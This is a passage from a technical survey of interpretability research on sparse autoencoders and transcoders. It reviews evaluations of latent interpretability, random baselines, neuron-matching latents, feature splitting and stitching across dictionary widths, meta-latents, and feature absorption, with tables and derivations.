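Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used automated explanations to compare two kinds of dictionary. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of MLPs and trained transcoders, most of them with a linear skip path, on the same MLPs. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, read 40 text snippets that activate a latent, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and wrote an explanation. The same model then used the explanation in three tests:

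- In detection, it sees 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 that don't, and has to tell them apart.
- In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and it has to say whether these are the tokens on which the latent fires.
- In simulation, it predicts the activation on each token, and the score reflects how well the predictions correlate with the real activations.

The table gives the autoencoder's score first and the skip transcoder's second. Added loss is the increase in the model's next-token loss when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's.

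| Model | Active latents | Added loss (%) | Simulation | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 1.10 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.47 | 70.2 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 86.4 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.30 / 0.42 | 67.2 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 86.9 |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.35 / 0.51 | 72.7 / 83.8 | 78.4 / 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 77.2 / 85.7 |
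| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 / 0.53 | 0.35 / 0.44 | 75.8 / 79.6 | 80.5 / 84.6 |

Skip transcoders did better in every comparison, but their lead in fuzzing ranged from 15 points on the smallest model to 4 on the largest. The skip path accounts for little of the gain in readability. On Pythia 160M with 32 active latents, a plain transcoder scored 85.4% on fuzzing, one point less than the skip transcoder, though it added slightly more loss than the autoencoder. Explanations of transcoder latents also held up better on weak activations. In their blind human rating, Dunefsky and colleagues had found a much smaller difference.

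All three tests measure whether a short description of when a latent fires predicts when it will fire on new text. None of them measures how the latent affects the model's later computation, so a latent could score perfectly without having any effect.

### Models with random weights

A latent might be interpretable only because of structure in the text the model reads, rather than anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and training a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, and the researchers could not explain them. They concluded that training creates structure in the model beyond what is in the text.

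The scores show this difference less clearly on larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions, including the models before training and versions with weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

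They scored 100 latents per dictionary with the fuzzing test. On the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlap across the layers, while the control stays near chance. On the smallest models, the trained version scores visibly higher than the random one, which fits the earlier result for one layer. Several other common measures, including how well the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors, were also closer between the trained and random models than between either and the control.

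Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that sparse structure in the input survives random processing. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sums of a few directions, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ is mostly zeros and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed, but the same sparse $z$ still describes the data, so an autoencoder can find it again. The other explanation is that random networks create some sparse structure of their own. When the researchers passed unstructured Gaussian vectors through a small random MLP, autoencoders could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as those from structured inputs. They don't know which explanation matters more in transformers.

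A further measure did separate the two. For each latent, they took its most strongly activating texts and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rises from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it tends to be lower and doesn't rise this way. Single-token latents are easy to explain, so a random model can get a high average score from very simple latents. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that a trained model's dictionary contains more than such latents, though they do not claim that it contains nothing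 more.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Another control keeps the trained language model and randomises the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three restricted versions of an ordinary autoencoder:

- A frozen decoder keeps the random directions it started with, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random rows, so training can adjust each latent's threshold and direction but not the pattern it responds to.
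- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but every direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They had noticed that ordinary training seemed to leave many directions near their starting points. In one run, the autoencoder explained 80% of the variance after a twentieth of its training, compared with 86% at the end, while most directions had hardly turned.

Their main results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents. For the ratings, GPT-4o-mini used a description of a latent to pick out the texts that activate it. The fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The table gives three other measures, averaged over three seeds, using BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

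| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder beat the fully trained dictionary by 0.008 on fact editing. On concept detection, the fully trained dictionary led the best baseline by 0.03, or by only 0.002 with JumpReLU. The paper's headline claim that random baselines match trained dictionaries is based on these gaps, but it uses the best baseline for each measure. The frozen decoder came closest on detection but did poorly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did well on editing but poorly on detection.

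Across two models, three layers and two activation functions, the fully trained dictionaries beat individual baselines by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

The editing score also needs care, because an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The score averages the share of intended changes that happen and the share of other facts that survive. For example, the researchers might swap some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. In one failed run on Llama 3 8B, a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. Every dictionary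 that Korznikov and colleagues tested on that model and on layer 19 of Gemma scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so very little can be concluded from the near-ties there. The scores at layer 12 of Gemma are further apart and more informative.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has practically no chance of lying within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any starting point. But a latent can still turn partway towards a feature. Writing $r$ for its starting direction, it can reach

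$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. If $u$ points along a feature, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 1/48, or 0.02, so 0.6 is a great deal of learning. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31. Under that limit, variance explained fell to 0.691, detection to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

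The frozen decoder has a different weakness as a control for ratings. Ratings depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is still trained. Freezing the encoder is the direct test, and it lowered ratings much more, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7. So the readable firing patterns come mostly from training, but a latent can have one without a fully learned decoder direction. This weakens the case for treating a good rating as evidence that the decoder direction belongs to the model. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a rejection of autoencoders, and they did not test transcoders.

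### Transcoder latents that match single neurons

Early comparisons treated neurons as the worse alternative, but recent work has challenged that view. Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, argue that circuits are already sparse in neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that attribution methods developed for transcoders can, in some settings, find circuits of ordinary neurons that are as sparse and faithful as circuits of latents.

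Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the neurons inside the transcoders themselves. Modern MLPs are gated, meaning that each neuron multiplies two readings of the input, $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$. For strong activations the neuron's value is close to the plain product, which can be rewritten as

$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

The value is therefore large and positive when the input lies along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and large and negative when it lies along the axis of $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. The researchers treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They count a latent as matching a neuron if its encoder row is close to one of these two directions and its decoder column is close to the same neuron's output direction. They define close as a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the transcoder.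 They chose these thresholds because the matching latents form a visibly separate cluster in most of the 13 public transcoders they examined.

In the late layers of Gemma models, matching latents made up 5.9% of the dictionary at 1 billion parameters and 37.1% at 27 billion. The increase is partly because the larger models have more neurons, while the transcoders stayed the same width. These latents fired more than ten times as often as the others, so they accounted for 57.9% of all activations at 1 billion parameters and 82.8% at 27 billion. In every model's attribution graphs, they made up at least 38% of the nodes in the last third of the layers. They were much less common in early layers.

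Templeton and colleagues had found little sign of this in Claude 3 Sonnet, where 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier study examined autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, and counted latents rather than activations. By that count, most transcoder latents don't match a neuron either.

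Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, the matrices that describe how small changes in the input change the output, to see which latents follow the MLP's own computation. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The matching latents alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. The full transcoder therefore responds to small changes quite differently from the MLP it replaces, and nearly all of the agreement comes from latents that copy neurons.

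They also built a replacement for the MLP that keeps only the most active neurons and adds one trained linear map. This replacement disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour.

Neurons still have the problem that led researchers to dictionaries. In an automated test of coherence, they scored about as well as latents on their strongest activations, but clearly worse on examples from the whole activation range. Neurons are also rarely specific to narrow patterns. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, researchers selected the latent and the neuron that best separated texts with the phrase from texts without it. The latent's strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron's almost never did.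 The selected neurons still separated the texts nearly perfectly, so a unit can detect a pattern very well without specifically representing it.

It is still unclear what the remaining latents correspond to. Some appear to combine a few neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons are active, and transcoder latents that mix two to four neurons respond to "red" more cleanly. Others may be left over from random initialization. In one TopK transcoder, the median encoder row of a non-matching latent had a cosine similarity of 0.48 with its initial value. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most live latents had moved away from their initial values, whether or not they matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only how latents respond to small changes, not to larger interventions, and nearly all their results are for dense models, which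 use every neuron on every token.

Initialization can also change what kind of latents a transcoder learns. Initializing the encoder with neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of latents whose encoder row had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron from 11% to 92%. Training also reached the same loss faster.

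## Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Researchers have compared many pairs of narrower and wider dictionaries for the same layer, and found that the wider ones contain new latents but also divide and recombine the narrower ones' latents. If latents matched a language model's own units, a wider dictionary would keep the narrower one's latents and add only those the narrower one had no room for.

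### From one base64 latent to three

Bricken and colleagues found the first clear case of feature splitting in a one-layer model. It involves base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary with 512 latents has a single base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of such a string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three, which together cover about the same text, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

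One of the three latents fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. They predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to digits. This is probably because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a second digit token rarely follows. The remaining latent puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responds to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The examples that activate it most strongly contain strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text, while those for the other two latents don't. The split therefore revealed something about the model that the researchers had not been looking for.

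Splitting also shows up in the words that latents promote. In the narrowest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes general words such as "denominator" and "remainder". A more specific version in the dictionary with 16,384 latents fires on "the" in machine-learning text and promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited width would recover. A narrower dictionary would represent the same features with less specific latents. If so, the choice of width matters little, and a narrow dictionary is a useful summary of a wide one. But when they linked related latents across widths, they found that latents merged as well as split, so the links did not form a simple tree.

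### Latents that a narrower dictionary lacks

Templeton and colleagues found similar cases on a larger scale in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionary of 1 million latents had one San Francisco latent, the dictionary of 4 million had two, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart nearby in the narrowest one, so the narrowest dictionary does not summarize everything in the wider ones.

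The dictionaries almost always had a latent for chemical elements that are common in the training text, but not for rare ones. The same held for cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The widest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so that frequency was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have an even chance of getting its own.

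Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but even in the widest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They add that a missing latent doesn't have to mean missing information. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Showing that a narrow dictionary is incomplete therefore requires showing that it fails to reconstruct something, not only that it lacks a latent with the right name.

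### Stitching

Leask and colleagues tested this with a method called stitching. They take a latent from a wider dictionary, add it to a narrower one trained on the same layer, and measure how the reconstruction error changes. Let $r$ be the part of the activation vector that the narrow dictionary fails to rebuild, $f$ the added latent's activation, and $d$ its decoder direction, with length one. On a single token, the squared error changes by

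$$\lVert r - f d \rVert^2 - \lVert r \rVert^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot d)$$

Suppose $f = 2$. If the narrow dictionary misses this content entirely, $r \cdot d$ is 2 and the error falls by 4. If it already reconstructs the content, $r \cdot d$ is 0 and the error rises by 4, because the stitched dictionary adds the content twice.

The researchers trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small:

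| Width | Active latents per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error falls with every doubling, by 18% at first and by 6% at the end. The table alone cannot show whether the wider dictionaries contain new information or describe the same information more precisely.

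Trying every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues compare each latent in the wider dictionary with the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one. They call the latent novel if the cosine similarity is below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent otherwise. When they added latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, one at a time, novel latents tended to lower the error and reconstruction latents tended to raise it.

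By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) are novel. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrow dictionary have a similarity of about 0.3. On text where it fires, the narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other text, while the wider dictionary's error is 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, closing about half of the gap in error between the two dictionaries.

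So the narrow dictionary is incomplete. If the wider one had only described the same content in finer detail, adding its latents would have raised the error. Variation between training runs doesn't fully explain the difference, because in dictionaries of equal width 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Novel latents also lowered the error in each of the next three doublings, up to a width of 12,288, so the narrower dictionary in each of those pairs was incomplete too.

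It is harder to say how incomplete the smaller dictionary is. The researchers repeated the comparison on two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, where the best threshold was 0.4. The share of novel latents therefore depends on a threshold that they picked separately for each model. Bussmann and Leask introduced the method in the post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, where they say they chose 0.7 somewhat arbitrarily.

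Adding latents also raises the number active per token, which lowers the reconstruction error for any dictionary. The post combines novel latents from several widths into a dictionary of about 40,000, which reconstructs better than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But a smaller combined dictionary, with 10,485 latents, already had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar width. A fair comparison would hold the number of active latents fixed.

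Reconstruction latents can't simply be added to the narrow dictionary, so Leask and colleagues swap them in by group. They link latents across the two dictionaries when their similarity exceeds the threshold, then replace the narrow dictionary's latents in each group with the wide dictionary's. Individual swaps generally raised the reconstruction error but almost always reduced the number of active latents. In these groups, the wide dictionary's latents mostly make the representation sparser and add little or no new information.

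### Why wider dictionaries combine features

In some of the linked groups, a latent in the wider dictionary resembles several latents in the narrower one, and appears to be a combination of them rather than a fragment of one. Such combinations lower the sparsity penalty because fewer latents are active at once. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, replacing the six separate latents with nine, one for each colour-shape pair, reduces the number active from two to one.

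Combining more properties into each latent reduces the number of active latents further, but it also requires a larger dictionary. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes need 30 latents with three active, or 1,000 latents with one active. No dictionary has room for every combination, so the common ones get latents first. Suppose a dictionary has the six basic latents and room for one more, which it uses for blue squares. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, the average number of active latents falls from 2 to about 1.89. If half of all shapes are blue squares, it falls to 1.5. The "blue" latent then no longer fires on blue squares, which is a form of absorption.

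A combined latent reduces the sparsity penalty more when the combination occurs more often in the text, regardless of how the language model uses it. A wider dictionary can therefore match the model's own features less closely, which undermines the conjecture that unlimited width would recover an ideal set of features.

Splitting and composition can also be two descriptions of the same change. Someone who follows only the "blue" latent sees it split into blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, while someone who also follows "square" sees the two merge into "blue square". The base64 case allows both readings, since a latent for digits in base64 could be a refinement of "base64" or a combination of "base64" and "digit".

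The stitching threshold treats mixes of two directions differently from mixes of three. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, an even mix of them has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, about 0.71, with each, which is just enough to link it to both. An even mix of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the narrow dictionary had all three parts. This mistake would show up in the error test, since adding the latent would write the same content twice. This is a reason to trust the measured change in error more than the count of novel latents.

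### Breaking latents into meta-latents

To look for composition directly, Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on another autoencoder's dictionary. The training data for this meta-autoencoder are the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, so it never sees the model's activations. It has 2,304 meta-latents and rebuilds each direction from about four of them on average:

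$$d_j \approx b + \sum_k g_{jk}\, m_k$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, $b$ is a constant vector, the $m_k$ are the directions of the meta-latents, and most of the weights $g_{jk}$ are zero.

The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents represent scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. Some meta-latents represent things associated with a concept rather than parts of it. The latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones and operating systems, but also one for Californian cities, which are not part of Android in the way that blue is part of a blue square.

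Leask and colleagues then tested whether a latent can be identified from its meta-latents. GPT-4o-mini read the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and chose the matching latent from five descriptions. It was correct for 73% of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong answers were random latents. Knowing that a latent relates to science and famous people is enough to pick a latent for Einstein over one for rugby, but it may not be enough to pick it over one for Isaac Newton. The test shows that the meta-latents capture a latent's general subject, but not whether they capture everything that distinguishes it.

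Reconstruction gives a more direct measure. The meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream would explain only about 5% of another random direction. The directions in a wide dictionary therefore share a lot of structure.

The remaining 45% is still large. Suppose that Einstein's direction has length one and that four perpendicular meta-latents contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to it. Their squares add up to 0.55, so the leftover has a length of √0.45, or about 0.67, which is longer than any of the four components. The leftover might contain whatever sets Einstein apart from other famous German scientists, in which case the latent is partly a feature of its own. It might also consist of other shared parts that were too rare to get one of the 2,304 meta-latents, or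 that the limit of about four active meta-latents excluded. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. It supports the claim that many latents share parts, but it doesn't show that those parts make up the whole latent.

A wider meta-autoencoder would not settle the question, because one with 49,152 meta-latents could explain all of the variance by copying every latent without breaking any of them down. The percentage also depends on how the original dictionary was trained. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), meta-autoencoders explained 55% of the variance for the largest BatchTopK dictionary but 42% for a Matryoshka dictionary, whose training requires nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. These meta-autoencoders were a quarter as wide as the dictionaries they described, so the 55% matches the GPT-2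 result only by coincidence, and the useful comparison is between the two dictionaries.

Researchers have offered two explanations for the shared directions. Leask and colleagues found that meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 latents. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from a dictionary of similar width and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in wide dictionaries are compositions of latents in narrow ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier suggested that related latents have similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, latents that fire on full stops in different contexts should all promote a capital letter next, so their directions should overlap. Latents that overlap for this reason could still be separate features.

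### Splitting as a choice of resolution

Splitting is not always a problem. A researcher who wants an overview of a model may prefer one latent for base64, while someone studying how the model handles encoded text needs all three. Bricken and colleagues suggest using coarse latents to find categories of behaviour and then finer ones to investigate them. For example, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the narrowest GPT-2 dictionary has one latent for days of the week, whose direction is close to the average of the individual-day latents in a much wider dictionary. However, GPT-2 may arrange the days in a circle, which separate directions describe poorly.

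Leask and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion and recommend trying several widths for each task. When they used single latents to classify text, the effect of width on accuracy varied across eight datasets. In a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, scores tended to fall as dictionaries got wider, but not steadily. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and their methods don't show which width suits a given task.

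This reply works better for a single topic than for a whole dictionary. A commenter on the stitching post observed that at any one width, some features are split too finely while others are too rare to have a latent. The widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, for example, has eleven latents for San Francisco but none for about two-fifths of London's boroughs. No single width covers all topics in equal detail, because the detail for each topic depends on how often it comes up in the training text.

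A change of resolution should also leave the finer pieces meaningful, but sometimes it doesn't. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports a case in GPT-2 Small, which the survey by Shi and colleagues summarises. The model has to work out who receives something in sentences with two names. It uses the order of the names, a simple two-way distinction, but the dictionary spreads this distinction over at least ten latents. These latents fire on small and mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognisable theme, so a researcher can learn nothing from them, unlike the pieces of the base64 split.

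It's also unclear whether splitting ever stops. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, where a finer ruler gives a longer coast. The paper tests this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on an artificial task that limits the number of meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew, although a penalty of 10 suppressed features altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept rising at every width. Whether the count levels off therefore depends on the penalty the researcher chooses, and for a real language model nobody knows the correct count to compare it with.

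A theoretical argument points towards endless splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) considers a dictionary wide enough to give every data point its own latent. If two latents with different directions together reconstruct a point, a single latent pointing at it can do so equally well with a lower L1 penalty. One latent per data point is therefore an optimal solution, much like the extreme case that Gao and colleagues had noted. The paper adds that much narrower dictionaries can sometimes reach the same optimum, for instance when points lie along the same ray from the dictionary's constant vector and can share a latent. When the researchers trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, the optimal solution used only four, one for each arm. Whether a language model's activations have such simple structure is an empirical question.

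### Near-duplicates within one dictionary

Even if the right width depends on the purpose, we can still ask whether a dictionary is well formed at the width it has. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) sets out five conditions for what it calls an atomic interpretable unit basis. Each latent should represent one concept, each concept should have only one latent, the latents should cover all the relevant concepts, none should be dead, and few should be active on any input. A dictionary has to omit or mix concepts if it has too few latents, and leave latents unused or duplicate them if it has too many. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that "too many" is relative to a chosen level of detail, and that nobody has verified the right number for a real model.

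They evaluated more than 600 dictionaries and paid special attention to the latents that contribute most to each token's code. They call a latent's share of the total activation its dominance:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

A language model tests whether a latent represents one concept by reading an explanation of the latent and ranking three texts by how strongly they activate it. Random guessing would be correct one time in six. The model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the highest average dominance, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The high-dominance latents scored lower in 65.2% of the dictionaries.

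The average gap is small and varies by activation function. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK and not significant for JumpReLU, though Zhang and Wang caution that their JumpReLU dictionaries may have had too many active latents for a fair comparison. The gap still matters for circuit tracing, because the latents that carry the most weight in a graph tend to be slightly harder to explain.

Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, which Zhang and Wang define as pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.7. In the median dictionary, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. In some of these pairs, the two latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For instance, a dictionary might have one latent for colour in one kind of sentence and another for colour in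 a different kind, but none for colour in general.

The researchers closely examined one pair of latents in a dictionary of about 65,000 for Pythia 160M. One latent fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". In one sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. The researchers then added each latent's direction, at equal strength, to prompts on which neither was active. Both directions usually raised the probability of the same target word, and their effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94, so the latents act almost as a single unit even though they rarely fire together.

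It is unclear how common such pairs are. Of the pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, as sharding requires. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other did, which is compatible with absorption. Zhang and Wang tested the effects of only one pair this way, so most of the others could be duplicates or useful refinements. Stitching can't distinguish duplicates from refinements, because it compares decoder directions and would link both latents in either kind of pair to the same latent in a narrower dictionary.

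## Tests where the correct feature is known

Comparing two dictionaries that describe a concept differently can't show which one is right. Some researchers have therefore tested sparse autoencoders in settings where the correct answer is known. One is synthetic data, for which the researchers choose the features themselves. Another is spelling, because anyone can check which letter a word starts with.

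### Absorption in synthetic data

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built activation vectors from four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each vector was the sum of the directions of the features present, each at strength 1. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They used these vectors to train an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them exactly, with one latent for each.

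They then made one change, allowing the second feature to occur only together with the first, still on 5% of inputs overall. This makes the first feature a parent and the second its child, just as "starts with S" is the parent of "short". The parent's latent then stopped firing when the child was present. The child's latent still fired in the right places, but its decoder direction became a combination of the two features. The other two latents remained correct.

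The sparsity penalty explains this result. Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of the parent and the child, both with length one. The input is $p$ alone 20% of the time and $p + c$ 5% of the time. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct both inputs perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | $p$ and $c$ | $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Code for $p$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
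| Code for $p + c$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Average L1 norm | 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27 |

The reconstruction error is zero with or without absorption. Absorption has the lower loss because it reduces the sparsity penalty, whether that penalty is on the number of active features or on their L1 norm.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that the L1 norm falls at every step from the correct solution to full absorption. Let $\delta$ measure how far absorption has gone, from 0 to 1. The parent's encoder row becomes $p - \delta c$ and the child's decoder direction becomes $c + \delta p$. On the input $p + c$, the parent's latent then fires at $1 - \delta$, and the child's latent supplies the missing $\delta p$. In their proof the child's decoder direction gets longer as $\delta$ grows, so the L1 norm falls all the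 way to 0.25. If we keep the direction at length one, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1, and the average L1 norm is

$$0.20 + 0.05\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

This still falls steadily, from 0.30 to 0.27, so training with an L1 penalty can move gradually from the correct solution to absorption. A penalty on the number of active latents gives no such gradual reward, because that number falls only when the parent latent's activation reaches zero.

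Absorption is less complete when the strength of the parent varies. Chanin and colleagues added some variance to it and recorded these activations:

| Strength of parent and child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 and 1 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 and 1 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent always adds the two features in the same ratio. If its direction has length one, an activation of 1.27 adds the child at its full strength of 1 and the parent at √(1.27² − 1), or about 0.78. The parent's latent fires weakly to supply the rest of the parent, and stops firing once the parent's strength drops below about 0.78. This is called partial absorption. A weaker form also appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

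BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, but it produced absorption too. In this experiment, the parent is present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and ten independent features on 15% each. That makes an average of 2.14 features per input, but the autoencoder could use only 2 latents. Full absorption reduces the number needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether absorption would persist if the limit were higher.

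The researchers know the correct features in these experiments because they generated the data; the data alone don't determine them. In the first experiment, two mutually exclusive features with directions $p$ and $p + c$ would have produced the same vectors. The absorbing dictionary would then have been correct, and $p + c$ would have been a single feature rather than a composition of two. As with the blue square, which description is correct depends on whether later layers read $p$ separately, and synthetic data have no later layers.

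### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues used the later layers of Gemma 2 2B to test for absorption. Their prompts give a few examples, such as that "tartan" has the first letter T and "mirth" has the first letter M, and then ask about a new word. The model is good at this task. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which is a classifier with one direction $w$ and a constant $b$, on the residual stream at the new word's token. The probe for S classifies a word as starting with S if $w \cdot x + b$ is positive, where $x$ is the activation vector. They trained the probes on 80% of the words, labelled with their first letters, and tested them on the rest.

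They then examined Google's public dictionaries for the same model, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly. They scored each latent as a classifier using F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of words with that letter on which it fires):

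$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

No dictionary matched the probes. Latents from dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those from dictionaries with a high L0 had the opposite problem.

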